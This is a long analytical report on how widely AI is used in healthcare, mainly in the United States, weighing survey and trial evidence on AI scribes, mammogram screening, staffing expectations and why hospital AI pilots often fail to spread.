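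In the two weeks to 4 October 2026, 27.6% of health and social care businesses said they had used AI, compared with 24.6% of all businesses. The figures come from *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* (2026), a compilation of the Bureau's data by the consultancy Kent Applied. The 27.6% is probably a little high, because the sector's figure was 24.8% two weeks earlier and 24.6% two weeks later. Each business answers only once every twelve weeks, so consecutive surveys reach different businesses and the results fluctuate. Over the twelve weeks to 4 October, the sector averaged 25.0%, 1.8 percentage points above the average for all businesses.

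The Bureau changed the question again on 19 October 2026 because of an executive order. It now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this used to be called AI, as Willison (2026) describes in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*. The new name probably did not confuse many employers, because the figure for all businesses only slipped from 24.6% to 24.2% and then rose to 25.0%. In that latest survey, for the two weeks to 1 November, healthcare was at 25.3%, so its lead over all businesses had almost disappeared.

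The figure of a quarter is low partly because the survey counts a dentist with three employees as much as a hospital group with thirty thousand. The sector also includes child care and other social services, and nursing and residential care homes used AI at about half the rate of doctors' offices and other outpatient care. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), by Census Bureau economists, reports that 18% of firms across all industries used AI last winter, but that those firms accounted for 32% of employment. Of the firms that used AI, 57% used it in only one to three business functions. The response rate was only around 10%, and firms that answer such surveys may not be typical of the rest.

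Healthcare workers, unlike healthcare businesses, fall below the national average for AI use. In a Census Bureau survey of 6,277 employed adults in March 2026, health workers reported less AI use at work than people in other occupations, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Health Care Workers Report Lower Workplace AI Use Than Peers* (2026). Both results can be right because a doctor's office counts as a user if one person handles its billing with AI, even if the nurses and the receptionist never use it.

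### Hospitals and the tools they run

The best figures for hospitals come from a national survey that the American Hospital Association ran between April and October 2025. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, analysed answers from 2,203 hospitals, weighted to represent the whole country, and found that 81% of US hospitals used some form of AI and 77% used generative AI. The person who knew most about each hospital's information technology was supposed to fill in the form, so the answers are more reliable on this subject than a chief executive's impression.

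Generative AI spread faster than hospitals had planned. A year earlier, 32% of hospitals had it and another 25% planned to adopt it within a year, which would have brought the share to 57%. Some of the rise may come from changes in the survey. The share of hospitals with predictive AI built into their electronic health record apparently fell from 71% to 57% over the same period, and hospitals are unlikely to have removed that much working software.

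Hospitals with at least one use had 9.4 on average, out of 16 that the survey listed. These were the shares for some of the main ones:

| Use of AI | Share of US hospitals, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Scribes | 73% |
| Predicting how inpatients' health will develop | 70% |
| Identifying outpatients at high risk | 59% |
| Helping to interpret medical images | 55% |
| Scheduling | 53% |
| Simplifying or automating billing | 53% |
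| Suggesting billing codes from the patient's record | 45% |
| Drafting messages to patients | 42% |
| Chatbots for patients | 32% |

Scribes reached the top of this list quickly, whereas prediction software has existed in some form for decades. A typical prediction tool monitors an inpatient's test results and vital signs and warns staff of possible sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It runs in the background for every patient in a ward, so it may cover far more patients than a scribe that doctors have to switch on.

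Richwine and colleagues found that hospitals in a larger group were 13 percentage points more likely to use AI than independent ones, after adjusting for other differences. Hospitals with health records software from Epic, the market leader, were 17 points more likely to use AI than those with other suppliers. The chief executives KPMG surveyed probably run large organisations, so AI use in those organisations may well be above 81%.

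An even higher figure, 93%, comes from a study by KLAS Research, which surveys users of health software, and the Center for Connected Medicine at the American hospital group UPMC. The study covered only 27 health systems (Pennic, 2026, *CCM and KLAS Research Report*), so 93% is 25 of them. If the sample were random, the 95% confidence interval would run from 76% to 99%.

The KLAS study's 93% counts only AI from outside suppliers. The closest figure in the hospital survey is lower, at about 71% of hospitals, based on the 88% of hospitals with AI that had a tool from a third-party developer. The KLAS study is more recent, but its sample of 27 is too small to tell whether the gap comes from another year of growth or from an unusually advanced group of health systems. Its figures for individual tools were 52% for scribes, 36% for billing and coding, and 32% for imaging. These percentages fit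 a base of 25, not 27, so they are probably shares of the systems that had AI.

Other surveys of health systems have produced different figures. Garewal cites a survey of 120 systems in which 75% had AI or planned to have it, and half ran at least three applications. Becker's Hospital Review's *The AI use case all health systems are adopting* reports that all 43 systems in a survey by Duke Health researchers and colleagues were adopting AI scribes. That count included systems at any stage of adoption, and only 53% reported a high level of success with AI in clinical documentation.

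### Doctors and nurses

The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) found that 72% of physicians used AI for at least one task in their practice, and another 9% weren't sure which AI tools their practice offered. The report describes the combined 81% as physicians "reporting any awareness or use". This figure is widely quoted as the share of physicians who use AI, including in the association's own press release, *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* (2026).

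The better figure for use is therefore 72%, based on the 1,342 of 1,692 surveyed physicians who answered that question. This is up from 38% in 2023, so use has nearly doubled, not more than doubled. Some of the 9% who were unsure may use AI without recognising it, since a doctor can act on a sepsis warning without knowing what kind of software produced it.

Physicians used AI for 2.3 tasks on average. The most common was summarising medical research and standards of care (39%), followed by writing discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes (30%). Only 28% used AI to document visits, charts or billing codes, although 73% of hospitals had AI scribes, and 19% used it to draft replies to patients, compared with 42% of hospitals. The comparison is rough because only about a quarter of the physicians worked in hospitals, but it is consistent with hospitals having AI tools that most of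 their doctors don't use.

Surveys differ on how often healthcare workers use AI. In a 2026 survey by Wolters Kluwer, 38% of doctors and 32% of nurses said they used AI several times a day, and only 9% of doctors and 18% of nurses said they never used it at work (*Clinical AI tool adoption is rapidly growing*, 2026). The polling firm Gallup found much lower use among healthcare workers in late 2025, with 41% using AI at work at all and 13% using it daily (Becker's Hospital Review, *Employee-leader AI use gap persists*). Gallup's sample presumably included receptionists, porters and others who rarely write notes or look up research, and some of the gap may be real growth between the two surveys. Wolters Kluwer, which sells software to clinicians, also has a commercial reason to present AI as a daily habit.

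### Consultations and scans

In August 2026, MGMA, an association for people who manage medical practices, polled 189 American medical groups about their use of AI in patient visits. Harrop (2026) reports that 17% used no AI, 38% used it in up to a quarter of visits, and 45% used it in more than a quarter. The share using AI in at least 76% of visits rose from 7% to 17% in a year.

If each group were at the middle of its band, AI would play a part in about 34% of visits at the average practice, but the bands allow for any average between 21% and 48%. Practice leaders estimated the shares, and a small practice counted as much as a large one, so the share of all American visits could be quite different.

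Records from individual organisations give more precise figures, which are generally lower. *Enterprise-wide simultaneous deployment of ambient scribe technology* (Wright, Nall and colleagues, 2026) describes an academic health system that offered a scribe to more than 2,400 clinicians in its clinics and emergency departments at once, on 15 January 2025. By 31 March, about half of them had tried it, but it had contributed to only 20.1% of visit notes. The tool was available almost everywhere it could be useful, so lack of access can't explain the low share. The share may have grown since, as these figures cover only the first ten weeks.

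A network of emergency departments had the same pattern over a longer period, from May 2024 to June 2025. According to *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload*, about half of the network's clinicians (166 of 329) used an AI scribe, but AI produced only 8.6% of notes. The paper also reports that 16.4% of patient encounters had an AI note, which is hard to reconcile with its count of notes because it would mean more encounters with AI notes than AI notes. With either figure, the tool was used for fewer than one in five patients.

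Adoption was lower still in a *Journal of the American Medical Association* study of 8,581 outpatient clinicians at five academic health systems. Of these clinicians, 21% had adopted an AI scribe, according to HealthDay's *AI scribe use modestly reduces clinical documentation time*. Only 32% of the adopters used it in more than half of their visits, according to Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time*. Therefore, only about 7% of all the clinicians used a scribe in most of their visits, even though all five systems would count as users of AI.

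Pilots can make AI use look much more widespread than it is, because they leave out most of the organisation. *Navigating Collective Bargaining Barriers to the Implementation of AI Scribe Technology* describes a health system that tried an AI scribe with some of its advanced practice providers, such as nurse practitioners, in the summer of 2025. They used it in 5,403 of 8,100 visits, or 67%. Their colleagues outside the pilot saw patients in another 32,983 visits. If none of those colleagues had a scribe, the share for the two groups together was 13%.

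None of these sources measures the share of scans that AI helps to read. The 55% of hospitals with AI for imaging could include one that runs it on every mammogram and another that uses it only for suspected strokes.

### Evidence from outside the United States

There is less European evidence, and it mostly concerns individual staff. The Dutch company Philips, which sells medical scanners and hospital software, sponsors a yearly survey called the Future Health Index. The 2026 edition covered 2,011 healthcare professionals in ten countries, including 204 in the Netherlands, according to ICT&health's *FHI 2026* (2026). More than half of the Dutch respondents said they had used their employer's AI tools more over the past year, and 45% used generative AI as a "buddy" to discuss work ideas with. The margin of error for the Dutch group is about seven percentage points.

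*Real-world evaluation of an ambient AI scribe in Spanish outpatient care* (Alcázar-Peral, Álvaro-de la Parra and colleagues, 2026) reports that clinicians at the hospital group Quirónsalud in Spain used an AI scribe 2.3 million times in 16 months of outpatient care, or about 144,000 times a month. That is well beyond the scale of a pilot, though the count alone doesn't show what share of consultations used the scribe. Most of the researchers work for Quirónsalud.

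Neither source shows what proportion of European hospitals use AI or gives a separate figure for hospitals in Asia. KPMG surveyed chief executives in several countries, so the American figure of 81% may not apply to all of those countries.

### Training and unapproved tools

In the AMA survey, 73% of American physicians had received some training in AI. Only 11% of those with training, or about 8% of all physicians surveyed, said they had received "a lot".

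Pennic (2026) reports in *KLAS Arch Collaborative 2026 Report* that even among clinicians who already use AI, fewer than a quarter agreed that they had received adequate training in handling AI-generated content. The data came from 12 organisations that use Epic's health records, according to *AI Insights from the Arch Collaborative 2026* (Anderson, Beyer and Blauer, 2026). Pennic describes these organisations as progressive, so training elsewhere could be worse.

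It is less clear how many staff use general chatbots, such as ChatGPT, without their employer's approval. The AMA found that more than three-quarters of physicians used AI at least once a week outside work. The most common professional use, summarising research, needs no connection to a hospital's systems, so a doctor could do it on a personal phone. But the AMA's 72% figure doesn't separate tools provided by employers from those physicians found themselves.

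Of the physicians surveyed, 71% were concerned about patients' privacy with AI tools from outside their institution, compared with 42% for tools it provided or sponsored. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) found evidence across American industry that workers can use AI when their firm hasn't adopted it. This makes some unapproved use in hospitals very likely, but it doesn't show how much there is.

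### Whether high use refutes the 2%

In the United States, 81% of hospitals use AI, and those that do have nine uses for it on average. These figures don't contradict KPMG's 2%, because a hospital can use AI without having scaled it. The share of hospitals that have scaled it could be anything from zero to 81%.

The nine uses make the objection stronger. They often include scheduling, diagnosis and billing, so many hospitals probably already have AI in several core workflows. Most of them seem to lack a complete rollout or good evidence of benefits. Records from particular health systems support the point about rollout, since AI often reached fewer than one patient in five even where about half of the clinicians used it.

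About 17% of medical groups used AI in at least three-quarters of visits, and 53% of the health systems in the Duke survey reported high success with AI in documentation. As a rough calculation, if these shares applied to the same organisations and were independent, 9% would have both wide use and success in one workflow (0.17 × 0.53). If a second workflow had the same rate and was independent of the first, 0.8% would have both in two workflows. The true overlap would probably be larger, but KPMG's 2% falls between these results, so high use of AI is no reason to think KPMG's figure is wrong.

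Because AI use is high, the 2% can't mean that most American hospitals are still waiting to try AI, or that AI tools are hard to obtain, at least for large hospitals in the United States.

The use figures are harder to reconcile with another KPMG result, that 41% of chief executives said their organisation was experimenting with AI or using it selectively, with limited impact. Nine uses is a lot for an experiment, but a chief executive whose organisation used nine AI tools could still choose that answer if none of them had made much difference.

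## Whether time saved by AI lets hospitals treat more patients

An AI scribe saves a doctor roughly 15 to 20 minutes per working day and lets them see about half a patient more per week. This only slightly increases capacity, the number of patients an organisation can treat in a given time at a given standard. Most of the evidence on capacity comes from scribes, because many hospitals have them and health records software logs how long each doctor spends on notes.

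The increase in patients treated may be larger when AI saves time at the step that holds patients up. An emergency department in London reported 13.4% more patients per shift with a scribe, but the study was weaker than the best research on outpatient clinics.

### Beccy Fenton's argument

Fenton, KPMG's head of healthcare, wants hospitals to redesign care itself. ICT&health adds that AI that drafts clinical notes can reduce paperwork without enabling clinicians to treat more patients, and that extra capacity requires changes to the entire care pathway, from prevention to follow-up. It doesn't attribute this explanation to anyone by name.

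For a time-saving tool to raise the number of patients treated, four things have to be true:

1. **The tool saves time**, even after staff have checked and corrected its work.
2. **The time comes in usable blocks.** Twenty free minutes at the end of a clinic are enough for another patient, but one free minute after each of twenty patients may not be.
3. **Staff give the time to patients**, not to their inbox or to getting home on time.
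4. **The next step in the pathway has room** for the extra patients.

If any of these conditions is not met, a hospital can save thousands of hours without treating more patients. A tool can also meet each condition only partly, for example if doctors spend half the saved time on patients and half on other work.

### A surgical clinic that saves 40 minutes a day

Suppose five doctors in a hip clinic each see four new patients a day, or 100 a week between them. One patient in ten needs an operation, and the hospital's operating theatre has room for ten hip operations a week, which is just enough.

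The hospital then buys a scribe that saves each doctor 40 minutes a day. A new patient's appointment takes 40 minutes, so each doctor can now see a fifth patient.

| Per week | Before the scribe | With the scribe | With the scribe and three more theatre slots |
|---|---|---|---|
| New patients seen in the clinic | 100 | 125 | 125 |
| Patients found to need an operation | 10 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Operations | 10 | 10 | 12.5 |
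| Growth in the waiting list for surgery | 0 | 2.5 | 0 |

With the scribe alone, patients wait less time for a clinic appointment but longer for surgery. After a year, the surgical waiting list has grown by 130 people, which is 13 weeks of operations, and surgeons replace the same number of hips as before. The scribe still helps the extra 22 or so patients a week who learn sooner that they don't need an operation.

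The example supports Fenton's main point, but it doesn't show that a hospital has to change the entire pathway. If the theatre had already been able to do 13 operations a week, the scribe would have raised the number of operations by 25% without any redesign. To raise output, a tool has to save time at the bottleneck. A scheduling program that fitted in an eleventh operation each week would raise output by 10% without saving the clinic's doctors any time.

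A hospital that clears one bottleneck will usually run into another, such as a shortage of beds or physiotherapists. Large gains may therefore require changes at several steps in patient care.

### What the randomised trials found

The 40 minutes in the example is generous. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a 2026 review, identifies two randomised trials as the best evidence on scribes. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports the trial at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) reports the one in the University of Wisconsin's health system.

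| | UCLA trial | Wisconsin trial |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 238 outpatient physicians in 14 specialties | 66 outpatient clinicians, 48 of them physicians |
| Design | Random assignment to one of two scribes, Microsoft's DAX Copilot or Nabla, or to no scribe | All 66 received a scribe from Abridge, with random assignment to an early, middle or late start |
| Length | Two months | 24 weeks |
| Time spent on notes | 9.5% less with Nabla, no significant change with DAX | About 20 minutes less per eight-hour day |
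| Burnout | Somewhat better scores with both scribes | Share with high work exhaustion fell from 56% to 35% |
| Number of visits | Not a stated outcome | Not a stated outcome |

For every eight hours of patient care, physicians typically spend about 2.3 hours on documentation, and the UCLA result of 9.5% would be roughly 13 minutes of that.

Low use limited the savings at UCLA. Physicians used the scribes in only 30% to 34% of visits, and about 15% of physicians who had a scribe never used it, according to *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026). The Wisconsin trial included only clinicians willing to use the tool, which may be one reason it found a larger saving. It had just 66 participants, so its estimates are less certain than a larger trial's would be.

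Both trials therefore support the first condition, that the tool saves time, although one of the three products didn't clearly save any. The evidence that the saved time comes in usable blocks is weaker. The Wisconsin clinicians saw a median of 50 patients a week. For a clinician who sees ten a day, saving 20 minutes a day means saving two minutes per patient.

Other studies have found that AI saves time in even smaller amounts. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap* describes a study of 99 clinicians in which DAX saved about 46 seconds per patient, while the time they spent on records after hours went up. Garewal reports that scribes saved physicians at the Permanente Medical Group, a large American practice, 15,791 hours of documentation. That is about eight years of full-time work, but spread over a very large number of visits.

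The after-hours result matters because many doctors finish their notes in the evening, and a scribe that shortens this work improves their lives without opening daytime appointments. In Wisconsin, work outside normal hours also fell, but the drop was no longer statistically significant once the researchers removed extreme values.

### Whether the saved time goes to patients

Since neither trial tested visit numbers, the best evidence comes from observational studies. In *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity*, Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues compared 1,809 clinicians who received a scribe with 6,772 who didn't, at five American academic health systems. They measured how each group changed over time, so lasting differences between the groups should not affect the result.

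Clinicians with an AI scribe spent 16 minutes less on documentation per eight scheduled hours of patient care, and had 0.49 more visits a week. Their total time in the health record fell by only 13 minutes, which suggests they spent some of the saved time on other work there, such as answering patients' messages.

The extra half-visit is relative to the comparison group. Weekly visits fell in both groups, from 28.2 to 26.8 for clinicians with a scribe and from 26.3 to 24.5 for those without. The scribe appears to have made the fall smaller.

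Comparing the percentage of scheduled hours saved with the percentage increase in visits roughly shows how much of the saved time went to extra visits. If all of it did, the two percentages would be about equal.

| Clinicians with a scribe | Documentation time saved per eight scheduled hours | As a share of scheduled hours | Extra visits per week (95% confidence interval) | As a share of earlier visits |
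|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 16.0 minutes | 3.3% | 0.49 (0.17 to 0.81) | 1.7% |
| Primary care | 26.9 minutes | 5.6% | 0.18 (−0.47 to 0.83) | 0.5% |
| Medical specialties | 12.5 minutes | 2.6% | 0.67 (0.29 to 1.05) | 2.7% |
| Surgical specialties | 7.0 minutes | 1.5% | 0.37 (−0.28 to 1.01) | 1.5% |
| Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | 27.6 minutes | 5.8% | 1.94 (0.95 to 2.94) | 6.3% |
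| Those who used the scribe in at least half of visits | 27.3 minutes | 5.7% | 1.02 (0.48 to 1.57) | 3.4% |

Overall, about half of the saved time seems to have gone to extra visits. The gain in capacity is therefore small as much because scribes save little time as because clinicians use only part of it for extra visits. Even if all the saved time had gone to patients, visits would have risen by only about 3%.

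Primary care is the clearest case of saved time not leading to more visits. Clinicians there saved more than twice as much time as those in medical specialties, but their number of visits hardly changed. Even the top of the confidence interval, 0.83 extra visits, would be an increase of only 2.3%. Rotenstein told TechTarget that the time saved in primary care was "actually a big deal", which may well be true for the clinicians, even if it didn't lead to many more visits.

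One possible reason is that primary care clinicians already had fuller schedules, at 36 visits a week compared with 25 in medical specialties. None of the five health systems required clinicians with a scribe to book more patients. Rotenstein and colleagues suggest that the extra visits may have gone into open slots, and a clinician with no open slots can't add a patient unless the schedule changes. A clinic could, for example, shorten its appointments from 20 minutes to 18, a small redesign of the kind Fenton recommends. The study didn't compare clinics that changed their schedules with clinics that didn't, so it can't show whether that would work.

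A second study supports this finding. *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* (Holmgren, Cynthia Fenton and colleagues, 2026) followed 1,565 physicians at the University of California, San Francisco, of whom 698 had a scribe. Those with a scribe had 0.80 more visits a week (confidence interval 0.05 to 1.56). They also billed slightly more per visit, which could reflect more care, more accurate coding or inflated coding, but does not mean they saw more patients. The university was one of the five health systems in the larger study, so the two results are not independent.

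In both studies, most clinicians chose whether to have a scribe. Clinicians who already planned to take on more patients might have been more likely to choose one, so some of the extra visits attributed to scribes might have happened anyway.

Clinicians' own estimates are much higher. In the 2026 survey by Philips, half of clinicians said AI had increased their capacity to see patients. The average increase was eight patients a week, according to Healthcare in Europe, or 16 times the gain Rotenstein and colleagues measured. The survey wasn't limited to scribes or to the United States, so the figures needn't match. But 46% of clinicians reported saving an average of at least 132 hours a year, or just under three hours per working week. The measured figures are more believable, because to see eight more patients in that time, clinicians would have to spend all of it on visits of about 21 minutes,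 including the notes.

### An emergency department that saw more patients

The strongest evidence against Fenton's argument comes from St George's Hospital in London, where emergency clinicians tried a scribe made by TORTUS and saw 13.4% more patients per shift. TORTUS's *47 minutes back per shift. One more patient seen* reports that the trial covered 24 clinicians and 4,664 patient encounters over six months, and that each clinician saved 47 minutes per shift. If one extra patient is a 13.4% increase, each clinician had been seeing seven or eight per shift.

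An emergency department is a promising place to turn saved time into extra visits. The next patient is usually already waiting, so a clinician who finishes early can see them immediately, without anyone changing a schedule. The saving at St George's was also about three times as large as in the American outpatient study, although a shift may last longer than eight hours.

The trial was part of a wider evaluation at nine National Health Service (NHS) sites in London, described in Great Ormond Street Hospital's *The use of Ambient Voice Technology with Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Observers at the main sites timed clinicians first without the scribe and then with it. TORTUS froze the software during the study, so updates can't explain the results. A separate group of health economists analysed the emergency department's data.

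A before-and-after comparison can't rule out other changes. If the waiting room was busier or patients had simpler problems in the second period, clinicians might have seen more of them per shift even without the scribe. The very small p-value that TORTUS reports (0.00018) makes chance an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't rule out these other causes. A trial that randomly assigned shifts to have the scribe or not would control for most of them.

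A hospital also doesn't necessarily treat more patients when each clinician can see more. St George's University Hospitals described the result as an increase in "patient capacity", but an emergency department can only treat the people who turn up. If arrivals stay the same, faster clinicians shorten waits and perhaps reduce the number of people who give up and leave, though patients who need a bed still have to wait for one.

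Observers timed appointments at only five of the nine sites. Appointments were 8.2% shorter with the scribe, and clinicians spent 23.5% more time interacting directly with patients, according to Health Innovation East Midlands. In a 30-minute appointment, that saves about two and a half minutes, so a doctor would need twelve appointments to save enough time for one more. The emergency department result suggests that scribes can sometimes raise capacity, but it is not a good basis for predicting their effect in an ordinary clinic.

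### Reading mammograms

AI can save a much larger share of the work when the task is narrow and repetitive. A Swedish trial of breast cancer screening randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their mammograms read either with AI support or by two radiologists as usual. Interim results showed that AI cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. In the full results, which Gommers and colleagues published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it.

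Mammograms suit AI for several reasons. Radiologists look for the same thing in every scan, and later diagnoses show whether they were right, so developers have good data for training and testing. The patient isn't in the room while the radiologist reads the scan. Above all, AI can remove the need for a whole second reading. A radiologist with 44% fewer scans to read has hours free, whereas an AI scribe saves a minute or two on each of many tasks.

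Radiologists are also scarce in many places, so their time is more likely to be the bottleneck. With 44% less work per scan, the same radiologists could in principle read scans for 79% more women (1 / 0.56 = 1.79).

A screening programme invites only women of certain ages and needs machines and staff to take the images, so the time saved doesn't mean 79% more women would have a mammogram. The more likely benefits are faster results, or more time for radiologists to read scans of patients who already have symptoms. The trial tested how well screening worked and how much reading it took, but not how radiologists used the time saved. It strongly supports the first two conditions of Fenton's argument and leaves the other two open.

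The higher detection rate may even put pressure on biopsy and treatment services. For every 1,000 cancers among the women screened, AI-supported screening would find 67 more at screening rather than later. Those women would need biopsies and treatment sooner, which is good for them, but a hospital with a full surgical list would have to make room.

Other image-reading tools may not save time. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* cites one study in which software that marks suspicious areas on scans increased workload.

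### Why 91% of chief executives expect more staff

Of the healthcare chief executives KPMG surveyed, 91% expect their workforce to grow over the next three years. If AI saved enough time to replace staff, they might plan for a smaller workforce. There are at least three possible explanations for the expected growth.

Demand for care is rising. In KPMG's 2025 healthcare report, Fenton wrote that surging demand forces governments to make hard choices between health and other public services, and that productivity "isn't optional". According to the same report, many chief executives hoped AI would help close a growing workforce gap. An organisation that can't fill its vacancies might use AI to cope with the shortage and still hire everyone it can find. But rising demand for care can't be the full explanation, because 89% of chief executives across all industries gave the same answer.

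AI creates new roles because hospitals need people to choose AI tools, connect them to health records, train staff and check the results. However, a hospital group with thousands of nurses and doctors would need relatively few people in these roles. They could explain some hiring, but not why nearly every organisation expects to grow.

**The savings are too small or too scattered to replace anyone.** The scribe studies fit this explanation well. At 16 minutes saved per eight scheduled hours, 30 clinicians together save one clinician's working day, but that time is spread across all 30 of them, so the hospital can't employ one fewer.

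AI can replace people when it takes over a whole job. After the Wisconsin trial, the health system extended its AI scribe to 556 clinicians, and the number of clinicians using a virtual scribe, a person who writes notes remotely, fell from 250 to 35. If an outside company employed those scribes, the health system's own workforce would not have shrunk, and its chief executive could still have expected it to grow.

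Employment figures don't yet show which explanation matters most. Health services in rich countries were adding staff for decades before AI scribes existed, so growth would be expected to continue if AI had little effect on staffing. It could also continue if AI had a large effect but demand rose faster. A better test would compare hiring at similar hospitals with high and low AI use. Until someone does that, the 91% is weak evidence about AI in either direction. It fits the small savings in the scribe studies, but it would probably have been high anyway.

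### Benefits that don't depend on patient numbers

Treating more patients is only one reason to buy AI. A hospital might reasonably want an AI scribe because its doctors are exhausted, patients dislike talking to someone who is typing, or the notes are poor. Fenton's argument doesn't count against any of these.

The evidence on burnout is encouraging but uncertain. Both randomised trials found improvements. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* reported that, among 263 clinicians at six health systems, the share with burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days with a scribe. That study had no comparison group, and in all three studies the clinicians knew whether they had the tool, which can affect how people answer questions about their mood. The 2026 review judged the evidence on scribes to be of limited certainty, partly because scribes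 could plausibly have no effect on burnout in a new setting.

Saved time may not be the main cause of the improvement in burnout. At UCLA, physicians with DAX did not save a significant amount of time, but their burnout scores improved at least as much as those of physicians with Nabla. Rebecca Mishuris, the senior author of the five-system study, told Mass General Brigham that the modest time savings were "unlikely to fully account for changes in burnout". Correcting a note may be less tiring than writing one while listening to a patient. If so, minutes saved are a poor measure of how much scribes help doctors.

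Patients may benefit too. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* describes a trial in which 68% of the patients surveyed said their clinician spent more time speaking directly with them than at earlier visits. Longer conversations leave less time for other patients, so a hospital may have to choose between improving visits and offering more.

It is less clear whether AI scribes improve notes and make care safer. In Wisconsin, professional coders found that diagnosis codes matched AI-drafted notes better than notes written by people, with average scores of 6.9 and 5.9 out of 10. But physicians at UCLA reported that clinically significant errors occurred "occasionally". *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* points out that an AI scribe can leave out details, attribute a statement to the wrong person or make something up. Neither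 trial was designed to show whether patients came to less harm.

Lower burnout could also raise capacity by keeping clinicians from resigning, an effect these studies would miss. A clinician in the five-system study saw about 27 patients a week, which is as many visits as scribes add for 55 clinicians. If scribes also kept one clinician in 55 from leaving, their effect on the number of patients seen would roughly double. Nearly all of the ten Wisconsin participants interviewed said they would be disappointed or would consider leaving if the health system took the scribe away. People don't always act on such statements, and the trial was too short and too small to measure resignations. A study that followed several thousand clinicians for a few years could show whether those with a scribe were more likely to stay.

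## What stops pilots from spreading across an organisation

A pilot usually succeeds under conditions that a hospital can't provide everywhere. It has a willing manager, a nearby project team, one set of data and temporary money. To spread the tool, the hospital has to connect it to more systems, test it on different patients, train far more staff and pay for it every year.

Academic case studies offer the best evidence on what stops pilots from spreading. Executives report many of the same problems in surveys, but most of the surveys' sponsors sell solutions to those problems.

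### Six steps from pilot to full use

In 2023, nurses at Erasmus MC, a Dutch university hospital, tried an AI alert for pressure ulcers, which are wounds patients can develop from lying still for too long. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence in Nursing Practice With Decubitus Risk Prediction Alerts* describes the pilot, which ran for about four months on three wards with 26 to 58 nurses each. An alert like this would have to get through six steps to reach a whole hospital.

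A tool that calculates each patient's risk needs a connection to the electronic health record, but other wards may record the same facts differently. If intensive care nurses score a patient's mobility from one to five and surgical nurses describe it in a sentence, a connection built for one ward won't work on the other. Pennic reports that in a KLAS study of 27 American health systems, 14 respondents complained of inconsistent data definitions across teams and 17 of reliance on manual workarounds and spreadsheets.

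The second step is testing on local patients. An alert might catch 80% of the patients who would develop an ulcer and wrongly flag 10% of the others on each of two wards, and still be useful on only one.

| Per 1,000 patients | Ward where 10% would develop an ulcer | Ward where 1% would |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alerts | 80 | 8 |
| False alarms | 90 | 99 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 47% | 7% |

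Nearly half the alerts would be correct on the first ward, but about one in thirteen would be correct on the second, where nurses would soon learn to ignore them. A hospital that had tested the alert only on the first ward would discover this after launch.

Hospitals also need to check for bias. Early pressure ulcers are harder to see on dark skin, so nurses may have missed some and left them out of the records used to train the tool. The tool could then underestimate the risk for patients with dark skin. In the KLAS study, 92% of health systems tested AI before using it, but only 44% had a dedicated data environment for the tests.

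Third, the hospital needs legal and safety approval. It has to establish whether the alert counts as a medical device, whether the supplier may process patients' data, and who is responsible when a nurse follows a wrong alert. An ethics committee's permission for a short study on three wards doesn't settle these questions for routine use.

Staff training is another obstacle. Erasmus MC chose its pilot wards largely because their managers were enthusiastic and wanted a different approach to preventing pressure ulcers. Managers elsewhere will probably be less keen on average, so the same software may produce worse results. There are also far more people to train. One hour each for 4,500 employees adds up to about two and a half years of one person's full-time work, and new staff keep arriving.

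After launch, someone has to monitor whether the alert still works. An update to the record might rename a field and cut off one of the tool's inputs without anyone noticing. Monitoring is also difficult when the alert works. If a nurse responds to a correct alert and prevents the ulcer, the record shows an alert followed by no ulcer, just as it would after a false alarm. Researchers can investigate such cases during a pilot, but they eventually leave.

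Finally, the tool needs a permanent budget. A grant, an innovation fund or a supplier's free trial may cover a pilot, but a hospital-wide tool competes every year with nurses' salaries and new scanners.

Most tools can fail even if no single step is especially hard. A tool with an independent 60% chance of success at each of the six steps would have less than a 5% chance of getting through them all (0.6⁶). *Understanding the integration of artificial intelligence in healthcare organisations and systems* reports about the same share at a large Canadian teaching hospital, where 4 of 87 AI projects had become part of regular services. About 82 were still in development, testing or early implementation, so more may have succeeded later.

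### A chatbot that worked in one department

*Sociotechnical Misalignments in Hospital AI System Implementation* (Yeow, Cleland and colleagues, 2026) traces a chatbot from a successful pilot to its closure at a government hospital in Southeast Asia with about 2,000 beds. The chatbot, called ChatAI in the paper, let staff look up rosters, drug information and clinical guidelines on their phones. The researchers interviewed 16 people and read the minutes of 19 meetings.

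The ChatAI pilot ran in the emergency department from May 2020 to mid-2021. Looking up the roster took staff 5 to 10 seconds instead of two or three minutes. The hospital launched ChatAI more widely in December 2023 and closed it in February 2025.

Part of the problem was who had access to ChatAI. Management wasn't sure the tool would help the whole hospital, so it bought 1,000 licences for 6,000 staff. The project team gave them first to senior physicians, many of whom didn't need it because they could look things up on their office computers. When the team switched to junior doctors and nurses, who are on the move all day, activations and queries rose fourfold.

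The team had less control over the data. Each department had to appoint someone to upload its information, and that person took on extra work with no obvious benefit to them. After the launch, the outside agency that managed the hospital's IT began requiring approval for every upload and couldn't keep up with the requests. The pharmacy had converted its spreadsheets to PDF files, which ChatAI couldn't read, so a doctor who asked about a drug got the whole file as an attachment.

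The worst loss was the roster, the information that users looked up most. The hospital planned to move to a new roster app around July 2024. The app had no tool for connecting to other software, and data-security rules also barred a link to ChatAI. Many active users switched to the new app. Others found what they needed in a shared folder system that the hospital had introduced since the pilot. At the end of the first year, the project team compared costs with benefits and recommended closure.

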